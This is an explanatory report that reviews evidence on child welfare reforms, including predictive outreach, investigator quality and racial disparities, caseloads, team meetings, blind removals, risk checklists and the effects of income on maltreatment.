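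Before launching the data-driven program, the county held feedback sessions with families, service providers and civil rights groups. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020), participants asked for staff who could build trust and for "an alliance, not a hierarchy." This was in effect a request for better hiring and training. Staff later found that offering goods such as diapers and formula was the best way to get families to engage.

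### What Hello Baby has achieved so far

Many of the families the model selects never take part. Lery and Benatar (2026) report in *Hello Baby* that by 2023 outreach workers were reaching 79% of families in the highest-risk tier. Of those they reached, 41% enrolled, and 36% of the enrolled families used services such as case management. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that about 12 of every 100 families in the tier used such services. The program has since grown, and the county says it enrolled 1,830 high-risk families in the 2024–25 fiscal year.

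In *Hello Baby*, Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026) compared children born since the program began with those born earlier. They found fewer investigations and confirmed allegations, but no change in foster care placements, the outcome the model predicts. The fall in investigations is some evidence against the fear that offering help would draw more families into CPS.

This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers compared the county only with its own past. Hello Baby started during the pandemic, and the county made other changes in the same period. In 2023, for example, it began to offer families transportation, household goods and support at home during investigations, without requiring a risk score or an open case. In 2024–25, 1,759 families received such help and 1,383 of them never had a case opened. The county credits the early help, but it doesn't say how many of them would have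 avoided a case anyway.

### Family strengths and case notes

Some researchers have looked for better information in caseworkers' notes about families, which, unlike most government records, can describe the help a family gets from relatives. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) describe growing support among researchers for tools that help workers build on a family's strengths. They worked with a large Canadian agency that was worried about keeping some families involved with it for too long.

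At this agency, workers and families agree on a service plan with specific goals. The goal of one plan was for a child to grow up with parents who handled conflict in a healthy way, and the steps included anger management. The researchers used a language model to find case notes relevant to such goals, and checked its answers against their own labels. They ran the model locally because the notes were sensitive.

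The tools could flag some signs that a case was progressing or going off course, but they missed developments that take a social worker's judgment to recognize, which is where workers would most have wanted help. Tracking progress this way is still closer to what workshop participants asked for than a risk score is. If a case stays open long after a family has met its goals, the agency may be more responsible for the delay than the parents are. However, the goals often describe what a family has to fix, so tracking them doesn't necessarily draw attention to the family's strengths.

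Case notes contain only what workers notice and choose to write down. Saxena, Moon and colleagues studied notes from a Midwestern agency in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023). They found that the child welfare system itself put families at risk, because caseworkers watched parents too closely and gave them little say in decisions. They warned against using the notes to predict maltreatment, since a model could learn the workers' biases along with the facts.

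## Hiring, training, supervision and caseloads

Workshop participants who wanted better hiring, training and supervision assumed that a different worker, or the same worker with more help or time, would make a better decision about the same family. This is hard to test because a family usually gets only one investigator. In Michigan, though, researchers can compare investigators fairly because of how child welfare offices assign cases.

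### How much investigators differ

Michigan's offices assign most investigations by rotation. A new case goes to the investigator at the top of a list, who then moves to the bottom. Over hundreds of cases, investigators in the same office should get a similar mix of families, so if one of them removes far more children than the others, differences between the families probably aren't the reason. Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Reform*, used this rotation to compare 908 investigators who handled 322,758 investigations between 2008 and 2016. They left out sexual abuse cases and repeat reports, which often go to particular investigators.

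They counted two kinds of mistake. A missed danger meant leaving a child at home whom CPS investigated again within six months. A needless removal meant placing a child in foster care who would have spent those six months at home without another investigation. Nobody can observe directly whether a removal was needless, because the child wasn't at home, but the rotation makes it possible to work out who made more needless removals.

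Suppose investigators A and B each handle 1,000 similar children. A removes 40, and 160 of those left at home have another investigation. B removes 30, and 155 of those left at home have another investigation. Both started with about the same number of children in danger, so B, who missed five fewer, must have removed five more of them. Yet B removed ten fewer children overall. A therefore made 15 more needless removals than B. The general rule is:

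difference in needless removals = difference in (removals + missed dangers)

In this example, that is (40 + 160) − (30 + 155) = 15.

Investigators who were one standard deviation better than their office's average made 70% fewer needless removals (1.6 fewer per 100 investigations) and missed 7% fewer dangers (1.1 fewer per 100). Baron and colleagues rated investigators on half of their cases and checked the ratings against the other half, so luck can't explain the result. A different threshold for removal can't easily explain it either, because an investigator who is merely more cautious misses fewer dangers but removes more children.

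The ratings depend partly on a value judgment. Baron and colleagues treated a needless removal as four times as bad as a missed danger. The ranking of investigators changed little when they instead treated it as about twice or eight times as bad, but someone who thinks leaving a child in danger is the worse mistake might still reject the ranking.

The definition of danger is a bigger problem. The paper's figures imply that about 70% of removals were needless. This is probably an overestimate, because an abused child would count as safe if nobody reported the abuse within six months. Some investigators may also have prevented later investigations by helping families, for instance by finding them childcare. Baron and colleagues assume that investigators affect later outcomes only by deciding whether to remove the child. An agency would still want more investigators who help families, but it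 would need to teach the others how to do this as well as how to judge danger.

### Whom to hire

These ratings don't help an agency choose between applicants, because each rating is based on at least 200 completed investigations. Baron and colleagues didn't test whether better investigators tend to be older, more educated or parents themselves, so their results aren't evidence for or against the parent advocate's view that agencies should stop hiring recent graduates without children.

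Selective hiring also requires enough good applicants. In an opinion essay, *How to Cultivate Child-Welfare Workers*, Riley (2020) argues that CPS attracts few good applicants and offers its hires little training and no career ladder. If that is right, an agency that raised its standards without improving the job would mostly have more vacancies, and its remaining workers would each have more families.

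The evidence about diverse hiring is better. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) used Michigan's rotation to compare how investigators treat Black and white children who are equally likely to be investigated again within six months. The study found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in placement. The table shows the estimated share of investigated children whom investigators placed in foster care.

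| If the child had stayed at home | Black children placed | White children placed |
|---|---|---|
| CPS would have investigated again | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| CPS would not have investigated again | 2.9% | 2.1% |

Only the gap in the top row, for higher-risk children, is statistically significant, and it depended strongly on the investigator's race. White investigators placed Black children more often than white children, by 8.4 percentage points, while Black investigators placed white children more often than Black children, by 5.7 points. Workers seem to be more lenient with families of their own race, and the great majority of Michigan's investigators are white. The researchers had to infer investigators' race from their names, so they will have misclassified some.

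This is evidence that it matters who is hired, contrary to the view that it doesn't because the rules cause most of the harm. It doesn't show that diverse hiring would make children safer. Hiring more Black investigators would probably mean fewer removals of Black children from the riskier homes, and whether those children would benefit depends on how foster care affects them. Earlier research in Michigan, which Baron and colleagues cite, found that children in borderline cases did better at school and had less contact with the criminal justice system as adults if they went into care. On that evidence, the white children whom white investigators left at home may have been the ones put at a disadvantage.

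Doyle (2007), who also co-wrote the Michigan discrimination study, found the opposite in Illinois. He again compared investigators who received cases by rotation, and found that children in borderline cases tended to do better at home. Both results could be right, because foster care and the families involved may differ between the two states.

The table may also overstate the risk of leniency toward the Black children in its top row. If people report Black families more readily than white families, some of these children were in less danger than the white children in the same row.

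The gap was also smaller among women, investigators in urban counties and investigators with a higher share of Black children in their caseload. Experience with Black families might therefore reduce the gap without new hiring, although urban offices differ from rural ones in many other ways.

### What training and supervision can change

Training could improve screening decisions by teaching screeners what else to ask callers, and removal decisions by teaching investigators to look for evidence against their first impressions. Few studies have measured whether training changes these decisions.

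One large state moved its training for new caseworkers from the classroom to the field. *The influence of field-based training on caseworker turnover* compared 2,365 caseworkers in three roles who joined during the change. Among workers responsible for children in state custody, those trained in the field had 39% lower odds of leaving than those trained in the classroom. If 30% of the classroom-trained workers left, about 21% of the field-trained workers would. The state didn't assign the training at random, and workers who stay longer don't necessarily make better decisions.

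Federal money also helps universities prepare students for child welfare jobs, usually students who promise to work for an agency for a set period. Evaluations of these programs tend to measure knowledge, satisfaction and how long graduates stay. Students who make this promise already want the job, and they may have to repay the money if they leave early. Longer service is therefore weak evidence that the teaching worked, and it doesn't show which children the graduates remove from their homes.

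Even workers who learn the right method may not use it, like the workshop caseworker who routinely overrode a checklist against the training.

Closer supervision might help with that, because a supervisor can question a decision before it affects the family. In Michigan, an investigator who wants to remove a child has to ask a supervisor to file a petition in court, but Baron and colleagues report that supervisors and judges rarely disagree with the investigator. Investigators in the same office differ so much that it is hard to believe nearly all their recommendations are sound. It seems more likely that the supervisors are a weak check, perhaps because they have too little time or know only what the investigator tells them.

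Reviewing petitions also can't catch cases where an investigator wrongly leaves a child at home, because nobody asks for a petition in those cases. To find those mistakes, a supervisor would have to review some of the cases that investigators want to close.

There seems to be no good trial of closer supervision on its own. An agency could run one by randomly assigning some new investigators to supervisors with smaller teams, then comparing both kinds of mistake. For now, the case for closer supervision rests mainly on common sense and evidence that investigators' decisions could be much better.

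### How many families each worker carries

A caseload limits the time a worker can spend on each family. Suppose an investigator has 12 open investigations and must finish each within Michigan's 30-day deadline. That leaves about 13 working hours per family for visits, interviews, travel and paperwork, or fewer than seven with 24 open investigations. An investigator short of time might not call a grandmother who could take the child in, or might not find the neighbor who has heard screaming.

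In the late 2010s, Indiana law limited each caseworker to 12 open investigations or 17 children in ongoing cases, in line with a suggestion from the Child Welfare League of America. The state still had large caseloads, a shortage of caseworkers and high turnover.

For hotline screeners, the time they have for each call matters more than the number of open cases. Allegheny County would have needed about nine more full-time screeners, an increase of more than a third, to spend an extra hour on each referral it received in 2017. Nobody seems to have measured how many decisions that extra hour would change.

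The best evidence on caseloads comes from foster care. New York City reduced caseloads at the private agencies that run most of its foster care, hoping that children would return home or find another permanent family sooner. In *Caseload Reductions in New York City*, Wulczyn, Feldman and Huhr found that the rate at which children left for a permanent home rose by 9%, and the median stay fell from 525 days to 475. They estimated that going back to the old caseloads would add 425 children to foster care over five years and cost $90 million.

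This result is encouraging, but Wulczyn and colleagues compared children before and after the change, and smaller caseloads were only one part of the city's strategy. The result also concerns children whom CPS had already removed. A foster care worker with more time can arrange visits and services that help a child go home, but that is a different task from deciding whether the child should have been removed.

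### How long workers stay

Turnover makes other reforms harder. When a worker leaves after a year, the agency has to train a replacement, and coworkers usually take over the families in the meantime. One parent told Stapleton and colleagues that workers who were happier in their jobs might care more about what they did. A retired administrator in the workshops said that giving workers what they consider good support helps keep them in the job.

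National figures are poor because agencies lack comparable statistics on turnover and caseloads. Older estimates of caseworker turnover range from 14% to 22% a year. Allegheny County DHS reports a rate below 15% for 2024–25. The year before, it had cut turnover by more than seven percentage points and increased its child welfare staff by 10%. It attributes these changes to simpler hiring procedures, wellness programs and a drive to fill vacancies. It also wants to standardize pay, give annual cost-of-living raises and train supervisors and managers.

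Federal cuts to Medicaid and food assistance could undo much of this progress. The county estimates that the cuts could increase neglect referrals by 20% to 30% within a year. If so, each worker would probably have more neglect referrals than before the county expanded its staff.

The kind of cases a worker gets may matter as much as the number. Michigan assigns cases by rotation, so some investigators get unusually difficult ones by chance. Baron and colleagues' caseload study found that an investigator's risk of leaving rose by 149% when the average predicted risk of their cases was one standard deviation higher. Investigators with an above-average share of high-risk cases had a 54% higher risk of leaving. A caseload limit that counts every family equally would not account for this, since an investigator with ten very dangerous cases may be under more strain than one with 15 mild cases.

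It is less clear how much turnover harms children. Youth Today's *Caseworker Turnover Hurts Kids and Agencies* describes a study of Milwaukee County, where turnover cost more than $1.4 million over 21 months in 2003 and 2004. The study also concluded that turnover had greatly reduced the chance of a permanent home for one in four children. But children who stay in foster care longer have more time to lose a caseworker, so some may have had several workers because of their long stays, rather than the reverse.

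More recent work hasn't settled the question. In *CPS Case Intensity, Workload, and Outcomes*, Zhou, McClanahan and Zhang (2026) linked eight years of records from one state and found that workers' experience was associated with what happened after an investigation. Their conference abstract doesn't give the size or direction of the association, and managers may give experienced workers different cases, which could explain it. *The effects of child protection social worker turnover on children and families*, a 2025 review in the *British Journal of Social Work*, calls the subject "a critical gap" in its subtitle.

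### Whether more caseworkers would be enough

The Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), a US think tank, argues in its *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* (2026), a guide for states considering predictive models, that hiring more caseworkers is not enough because "even the best-trained professionals can only act on the information available to them." FREOPP also supports investing in the workforce, but says a model helps an agency use information it already has and direct limited staff time to the children at greatest risk.

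This argument is strongest at the hotline. Critics say Kentucky's intake system doesn't link repeated reports. In such a system, even a skilled screener may treat a third call about a child as an isolated complaint. More training won't fix that, but listing the earlier calls on the screener's computer would, without predicting anything. The example is therefore a stronger case for better records than for a risk score.

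Workers also produce much of the information that FREOPP treats as fixed. A screener with more time can ask the caller better questions, and an investigator who gains a child's trust may learn something that isn't in any database. Hiring and training can therefore give an agency more information as well as more people to act on it.

Good decisions depend on more than information. Some Michigan investigators made far fewer mistakes than others in the same office who handled similar families under the same rules. More information didn't close racial gaps. Among children with the same risk of another investigation, screeners were 8% more likely to send a Black child's case for investigation than a white child's. Investigators, who saw nearly everything the screeners had seen and had weeks to learn more, were 50% more likely to remove the Black child.

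One CPS worker took almost the opposite view to FREOPP, and thought models were unnecessary because good social workers already know their high-risk cases. The Michigan figures partly support the worker's view. Investigators placed children who would have had another investigation if left at home in foster care about four times as often as other children of the same race, so they could clearly recognize some of the danger. They still left most of the higher-risk children at home. That wasn't always a mistake, since a second investigation may find a problem too small to justify removal.

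The Northampton County trial is a more direct test of the worker's claim. Seeing a score changed supervisors' decisions there, though it should have made little difference if they had already known from the records which cases were high risk. The worker was also talking about good social workers, but an agency has to rely on all its workers to protect children.

FREOPP is therefore right that a score can add something to the judgment of trained staff, but this doesn't show that a score is a better purchase than more staff. To test that, a county would have to use scores for some families, spend the same amount on more worker time for others, and compare how the children did.

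### Sharing out the hardest cases

An agency could also get more from its current workers by assigning families according to investigators' strengths instead of by strict rotation. Some Michigan investigators were especially good with high-risk cases. Those one standard deviation stronger with such cases made 57% fewer needless removals in high-risk cases and missed 8.5% fewer dangers, though they did slightly worse in low-risk ones.

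Baron and colleagues simulated a system that lets investigators trade cases within their county. An investigator who is good with high-risk families might take two of those cases in exchange for three easier ones. Under the researchers' preferred assumptions, needless removals fell by about 11% and missed dangers by about 1%, without any new staff. The gains depend on how much investigators dislike high-risk cases, which the researchers had to assume, and real investigators might not behave as the simulation predicts.

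The plan uses a predictive model to decide which cases are high risk, so it isn't a low-tech alternative. Los Angeles County similarly uses a model to alert supervisors to complex new investigations so they can give those cases more attention. Families might object less to a score that helps choose their investigator than to one that helps decide whether to investigate them. But the agency would still be scoring them, and an investigator who is assigned a case because it was rated high risk will probably guess that it was.

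An office might be able to assign cases by a simpler rule, without the score. Zhou and colleagues found that the strongest predictors of deeper CPS involvement included the child's age and the number of alleged perpetrators, which a manager can read from the report. The office could send cases involving a child under six and two alleged perpetrators to the investigators who handle such families best. Nobody has shown how much of the simulated benefit an office would get from such a crude rule.

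Investigators who take the hardest cases need something in return, whether or not the agency uses a predictive model. When Baron and colleagues simulated a system that ignored investigators' preferences, 22% of investigators ended up at least 10% worse off, and those who were best with high-risk families lost the most. Difficult caseloads also make investigators more likely to leave, so an agency that gave its best investigators the hardest cases and offered nothing in return could soon lose them.

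## Deciding in teams and with checklists

An agency can also change how its current workers reach a decision by having them discuss each case with colleagues, answer a fixed list of questions, or follow a guide for talking with the family. Workshop participants suggested all of these, though none of the impacted parents did.

### What a team adds to one worker's judgment

A screener working alone might turn away the teacher's call about the seven-year-old, because dirty clothes aren't neglect. In a team meeting like Larimer County's, a colleague might ask who looks after the child at night, and the supervisor might have someone phone the school before the team decides.

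A group does better than one person if its members make different mistakes. If three screeners each judge 70% of referrals correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If all three share a prejudice or rely on the same misleading summary, they will tend to be wrong together, and voting will help much less. This may be why some of the people Stapleton and colleagues interviewed wanted diverse teams in particular.

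The Larimer trial didn't compare teams with individual screeners. The better evidence on teams concerns decisions about removing children from home. The Annie E. Casey Foundation, a US charity, developed Team Decision Making in the 1990s. Under this approach, a caseworker calls a meeting whenever a safety concern might lead to foster care. According to the California Evidence-Based Clearinghouse's *Team Decision Making*, the meeting normally takes place before the child leaves home or, in an emergency, before the first court hearing. Parents can bring anyone who supports them. Child Trends' *Team Decision Making May Empower Child Welfare Decision Making and Improve Outcomes* explains that a trained facilitator guides the group toward the least restrictive way to keep the child safe. If the group can't agree, the caseworker and supervisor decide.

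In the seven-year-old's case, the mother might explain that she works nights and has lost her babysitter. A grandmother might offer to sleep at the apartment, and the group might agree on a plan that the caseworker will check each week. These meetings guard against one worker's bias and bring in people who know things the agency doesn't, although the agency still makes the final decision.

Child Trends (2022) describes its evaluation as the first randomized trial of the method. The trial ran in two Missouri counties from 2015 to 2019, and the analysis covered 1,423 children in 709 cases. The researchers assigned 441 of the cases to a meeting and 268 to the usual services. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Study* reports that agencies removed fewer of the children in the meeting group over the following year, and that families and caseworkers were satisfied with the approach. The foundation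 is promoting its own method, but it didn't carry out the evaluation.

Facilitators are supposed to emphasize preventing removal, and the trial suggests they succeed. Whether preventing removal is good for children depends on how safe they are at home, which later hotline reports measure only roughly.

An evaluation in Washington State compared children in offices that had started similar family meetings with children in offices that hadn't yet. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Family Team Decision-Making* puts the effect at almost zero (−0.004). The Missouri trial deserves more weight, because offices that adopt meetings early may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, an agency shouldn't assume it will get Missouri's results.

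### Hiding the family's race from the team

In a blind removal meeting, a team that doesn't know the family's race decides whether a child should go into foster care. Nassau County, New York, pioneered the method around 2011. An investigator visits the family as usual and concludes that a child may need to be removed. The agency deletes names, race, address and other identifying details from the paperwork, and the investigator presents the case to a committee of managers. The committee might learn that a seven-year-old is alone at night and that the mother has been investigated twice before, but not her name or the town she lives in.

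Nassau's committee already reviewed removals, so the only change was what its members knew. One employee said that when you hear the names of certain towns, "automatically you think the worst of that particular community."

That remark comes from *A case study in public child welfare* (Pryce, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which made the method famous. The researchers spoke to 30 employees in two New York counties where racial gaps in foster care had narrowed. In County A, evidently Nassau, Black children were 15 times as likely as white children to be in foster care in 2010 and 11 times as likely in 2013. Most participants there thought blind removals had helped.

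This is weak evidence that they did. In their guiding question, the researchers told employees that their county had lowered its numbers and asked what might have caused it, so they were unlikely to hear that the improvement was a coincidence. The other county, where employees didn't mention blind removals, did better, with its ratio falling from 6 to 3 in a single year.

Pryce then gave a more dramatic figure in a TED talk, saying that Black children made up 57% of those entering foster care in Nassau in 2011, but only 21% after five years of blind removals. Two outlets later obtained data from New York State. The table compares the figures in *Color Blind Ambition* (2021), published jointly by California Health Report and the news site The Imprint, with those in Child Welfare Monitor's *The power of wishful thinking*.

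| Year | Black share of children removed, California Health Report | Black share of children removed, Child Welfare Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | not given | 45.2% |
| 2010 | 54% | 56.7% |
| 2012 | not given | 45.5% |
| 2014 | 62% | 57.4% |
| 2016 | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| 2019 | 52.5% | 45.1% |
| 2020 | 42% | 49.5% |

It isn't clear why the two sets of figures differ. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, told California Health Report that the Nassau data included multiracial children in some years but not others. Neither set has a figure close to 21%, and both show the share rising again after 2016.

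Some of this change is probably chance. Nassau removed 429 children in 2009 and 91 in 2020. With 91 children, chance alone could easily move the percentage by 10 points in either direction. The fall in removals also means that much more was changing in the county than its paperwork.

In October 2020, without waiting for better evidence, New York State required every county to develop a blind removal process. In a memo to county commissioners, *The Blind Removal Process and Kin-First Firewall*, Ogundimu (2020) called the method "an effective strategy" for reducing racial disparity and cited an earlier report by Pryce's team.

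Kent County, Michigan, began its own version in August 2019, which gave researchers a better test. Michigan calls the practice "anonymous removal" to avoid ableist language, according to OPRE (2024), a federal research office. The county removed 78 Black children in the first year, down from 110 the year before. But it also reported that total removals had fallen by about half, and that children of color made up a slightly larger share of those in foster care.

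*The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) compared Kent with other Michigan counties before and after the change. It found no evidence that blind removals affected racial gaps in removal decisions, but it did find that removing a child took substantially longer. The extra time may allow more careful decisions, but it may also leave children in danger for longer.

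They argue that the method had little to fix, since investigators removed similar shares of the Black and white children they investigated. In their view, Black children are overrepresented in foster care mainly because CPS investigates them more often. The Michigan discrimination study by Baron and colleagues made a different comparison, and found that investigators were 50% more likely to remove a Black child than a white child with the same risk of another investigation. These findings don't necessarily conflict. Overall removal rates can be similar despite unequal treatment if the Black and white children differ in risk, or live in counties that remove children at different rates.

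Even if investigators are biased, a blind meeting may not do much about it, because the investigator has met the family and decides how to describe it to the committee. An investigator who is too lenient with a white family may also never bring the case to a meeting.

Los Angeles County tried blind removals in two offices from August 2022 to August 2023. *Beyond Blind Removal* (Howard, Franke and colleagues, 2024) found that Black children remained overrepresented among those removed in both offices. The pilot was too small and too poorly controlled to settle much. *Flying blind* (Cohen, 2024), a critical review of the evaluation, points out that the pilot had no comparison office and that one office was running other programs to reduce racial gaps during the pilot. In the West Los Angeles office, only 21 of the 46 children in removal cases had a blind review. The panel agreed with the plan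 to remove 19 of them, and the other two children's situations had reportedly stabilized.

### How a checklist produces a risk level

Structured Decision Making includes separate tools for different decisions. At the hotline, a screener compares the allegation with written definitions and answers a series of yes-or-no questions to decide whether the agency should respond and how quickly. After visiting the family, an investigator fills in a risk assessment, the part most like a predictive model.

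The investigator answers fixed questions on topics such as earlier investigations, the number of children and the parents' drug use. Each answer is worth a set number of points, which the developers chose by studying which families in past cases had come back to CPS. The investigator adds up the points, usually with separate totals for neglect and abuse, and the higher result determines a risk level such as low, moderate, high or very high. Investigators can override that level if they give a reason, often with a supervisor's approval. Certain facts, such as a serious injury to a very young child, raise the level automatically.

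In an example with invented points, the seven-year-old's family gets two points for an earlier neglect investigation, one for having three children and one for the mother's heavy drinking. The family is rated moderate risk because its total is four and the high-risk range starts at five. If the investigator also decides that the mother has a mental health problem, the extra point moves the family to high risk.

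A checklist like this is a simple statistical model that a person calculates by hand. It differs from the AFST mainly in that it uses far fewer facts and a worker can include things learned from the visit.

### Whether checklists predict anything

In March 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the US federal agency that oversees child welfare, published *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, which describes manual tools as slow to complete, prone to human error, and based on questions and weights with "minimal predictive accuracy." ACF wants states to consider predictive models, which it calls more accurate and more consistent.

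Research on checklists supports only part of this. *Predicting Child Maltreatment* (Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge, 2017) combined 30 studies of 27 risk assessment instruments and found an average AUC of 0.68. Instruments with statistically chosen weights did better than those that relied on workers' judgment. The average is below the 0.76 of AFST Version 2 but well above guessing, so "minimal" is too harsh for checklists in general.

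ACF is probably right that a good predictive model is more accurate than a checklist, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The AFST's accuracy figure is for predicting placement among families the county had investigated, while the checklist studies covered different families and outcomes. An agency choosing between the two would need to test both on the families it serves.

Checklists can also make workers more consistent. Baird, Wagner and colleagues (1999), in *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services*, had several people rate the same case files. Raters agreed more often when using Michigan's Structured Decision Making checklist than when using instruments that left them to weigh the facts themselves. The researchers belonged to the organization that developed Structured Decision Making. It is also easier to agree about a file than about a family visit, where two workers might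 notice different things. A computer will always be more consistent in a narrow sense, since it gives the same score whenever it gets the same records.

Some supporters of predictive models would keep checklists. FREOPP (2026) says the two work best together, because a worker fills in a hotline or safety assessment with new information from the caller or the investigation, while a model finds patterns in old records. This is a better argument for using a model than ACF's. If a father moved out yesterday, a caller can tell the screener, but the county's database probably won't show the change yet.

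### Checklist scores compared with case notes

*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) compared how well assessment scores and caseworkers' notes predicted how a case would end. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and Carnegie Mellon University, studied 277 families at a Midwestern agency that helps parents reunite with their children. Parents rated their own attitudes to parenting in one of the agency's two assessments, and caseworkers rated the family's home, safety and relationships in the other.

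The researchers trained 14 models on the scores, the topics in the notes, or both. The best model that used only scores was correct for 86.4% of families, but it identified just 16.7% of the cases in which children did not go home to their parents. Its overall accuracy was high mostly because most children did go home. The best model that used only notes identified 35.7% of the cases in which children did not.

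Moon and colleagues conclude that risk assessments are largely irrelevant to how these cases end, and they recommend moving away from prediction. Their results are too uncertain to support such a broad conclusion. The best scores-only model used data on 145 families. Its 16.7% success rate is one in six, and both of its percentages would fit a test on 44 families in which only six cases ended without reunification. If the test was that small, one more correct prediction would have doubled the success rate. The difference between the results from scores and notes could easily be due to chance.

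The study also didn't test Structured Decision Making or try to predict abuse. Some scores were missing because parents had refused the assessment or were in jail or the hospital, and those families may have been among the least likely to reunite.

Case notes can show what a single score leaves out. In an earlier analysis of case notes, Saxena and colleagues found that a family's risks and strengths changed over the course of a case and affected one another, so no assessment at one moment gave a complete picture. For example, a mother might lose her apartment in March, move in with her sister in April and start drinking again in June. Computer scores and checklists both have this problem, but an agency can reduce it by repeating the assessment.

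### When workers decide first and fill in the form afterward

Workers can choose checklist answers that give the result they want, as workshop participants complained. In the invented example, an investigator who thinks the child should be in foster care can get the family rated high risk just by deciding that the mother has a mental health problem. An investigator who wants to close the case can call her drinking moderate. Both answers are matters of judgment, so neither investigator has to lie.

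A worker who doesn't want to change the answers can use the override. One caseworker admitted doing this routinely, against the training, and was apparently turning visits due within ten days into more urgent ones.

This problem also occurs outside the United States. In *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools*, Gillingham and Humphreys (2010) found that workers in Queensland, Australia, often made up their minds before completing the Structured Decision Making forms. When this happens, an agency's records appear to explain its decisions but were written to justify them. The records could also mislead anyone who later uses them to train a predictive model.

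Some participants reasonably responded to this complaint by calling for better training and accountability. An agency could start by using information it already has to count how often each worker overrides the result and in which direction. A supervisor could also check a sample of answers against the case file, or have a second worker complete the form for the same family.

But if an agency punishes every override, workers may follow the checklist even when they can see that it's wrong, as some participants feared they would do with a predictive score. The agency could instead rely on questions whose answers workers can't easily manipulate, such as how many earlier investigations there were. A computer can answer most of those without help, though, so the checklist would be much like a small predictive model.

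Training alone is unlikely to be enough, since the caseworker who escalated cases knew what the training said. Finding out why workers override the tool would be more promising. A worker who overrides it because they fear being blamed for a child's death needs a different response from one who keeps seeing dangers the checklist leaves out.

### Signs of Safety and its English trials

In Signs of Safety, which Andrew Turnell and Steve Edwards developed in Western Australia in the 1990s, the worker and family discuss what people are worried about, what is working well and what needs to happen next. They write the answers in plain language instead of adding up points, and each person rates the child's safety from 0 (the child is in serious danger) to 10 (CPS can close the case).

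The worry might be that the seven-year-old was alone on three nights last week and could be hurt in a fire. His mother gets him to school every day, and his grandmother lives nearby. The next step is for his grandmother to stay with him on the nights his mother works. If the mother rates his safety at 7 and the worker rates it at 3, the worker asks what would have to change to raise the 3 to a 4. The ratings are meant to start a conversation and don't predict anything.

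The British government paid for a large trial of the model in ten English local authorities, which run child protection there. Baginsky, Moriarty and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Signs of Safety in 10 Pilots*, found that social workers generally liked the model and that many parents understood the social workers' concerns. A follow-up, *Evaluation of MTM's Signs of Safety Pilots* (2020), compared outcomes for children in the pilot areas with those in other areas and found no strong evidence that the model improved them. Sheehan, O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) reviewed earlier research in *Signs of Safety* and found little or no evidence that the model reduced the number of children in care.

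These results could have missed a small benefit from Signs of Safety, because whole authorities adopted it, social workers used it to different degrees, and other parts of their work were changing too. But the evidence that it reduces removals or makes children safer is much weaker than the evidence the Larimer trial provides for a predictive score. The stronger reason to use it is that it may help parents understand and take part in decisions about their children.

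### What structure adds without a score

Even a well-organized discussion can miss danger. In Larimer County, teams working without the risk tool's scores missed it for some of the highest-scoring children. A team can't easily compare today's referral with thousands of old ones, and neither can a worker using Signs of Safety. A checklist makes a rough comparison because its developers based its weights on past cases.

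Meetings also take a lot of time. If five workers spent ten minutes discussing each of Allegheny County's 80 or so daily screening decisions, the county would need about 67 hours of staff time every day, or more than eight full-time workers. Holding meetings only for difficult referrals and possible removals would make more sense.

Teams and checklists can add information that isn't in any database, such as a grandmother's offer to stay overnight. They also give parents something specific to answer. A mother who reads that her son was alone on three nights last week can say that his aunt was there on two of them, and the worker can call the aunt. The family isn't present when someone calls the hotline, but a screener can still ask the caller, such as a teacher, who else might know about the situation.

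## Money, legal help and changes to the law

A team discussing a referral can only respond to a family that somebody has already reported. Some workshop participants wanted to act earlier, by giving families money or changing the laws on reporting. One wanted to repeal the law that sets deadlines for parents whose children are in foster care. Better legal help for parents is a closely related reform, though it isn't on the workshop list, because it also works from outside the agency to change what happens to a family.

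### How a lack of money turns into a report

If a seven-year-old is alone at night because his mother is at work and can't afford a babysitter, poverty has put him in danger, even if she is doing her best.

Poverty also brings families into contact with more people who have to report them. A mother who asks for help with childcare at a shelter or a public clinic will probably meet several mandated reporters, while a wealthier mother with the same problem can hire a sitter without telling anyone. The head of a private agency told Stapleton and colleagues that "people can't ask for help without a report."

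Cash could pay for the sitter and spare the mother from asking for help. But some parents may be poor and neglectful for the same reason, such as depression or addiction, and cash might do little for their children.

In some Allegheny County cases, a lack of money may be the whole problem. Allegheny County DHS reports that 95 of its open cases without a foster care placement, or 18%, received only goods or transportation passes in 2024, and it thinks those families should have got help elsewhere. The other 82% received something more, so the figure doesn't suggest that most cases are only about poverty. Money might not have been enough for all 95 either, since some parents may have turned down other services.

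### What extra money does in a child's first years

Researchers test whether money itself makes a difference by comparing similar families who received different amounts for reasons unrelated to how they treat their children. For example, US parents of a baby born in late December can claim tax benefits for that year, while parents of a baby born in early January have to wait another year.

*Income and Child Maltreatment* (Rittenhouse, 2023) used this cutoff to compare children in California, linking birth records from 1999 onward to CPS records. The main results cover first-born children in families with low predicted incomes. A December birth brought these families an average of $2,881 more in the baby's first year. Rittenhouse left out the births closest to January 1 because parents and doctors can sometimes shift a delivery by a few days.

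| Outcome | Change per extra $1,000, through age 2 | Change from a December birth, through age 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | −2.9% | −9% |
| Investigations | −3.3% | −11% |
| Confirmed referrals | −4.0% | −13% |
| Days in foster care | −8.0% | −22% |

The percentages in the last column are larger partly because they reflect the whole tax benefit, not just $1,000 of it. The gap between December and January babies appeared only after the refunds arrived, and Rittenhouse found no similar gap around other holidays. These checks make it likely that the money caused the difference.

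The families with December babies got the money sooner, when many parents are short of cash and babies are especially vulnerable, but they didn't get more of it over childhood. The results therefore can't show what the same payment would do for the family of a ten-year-old.

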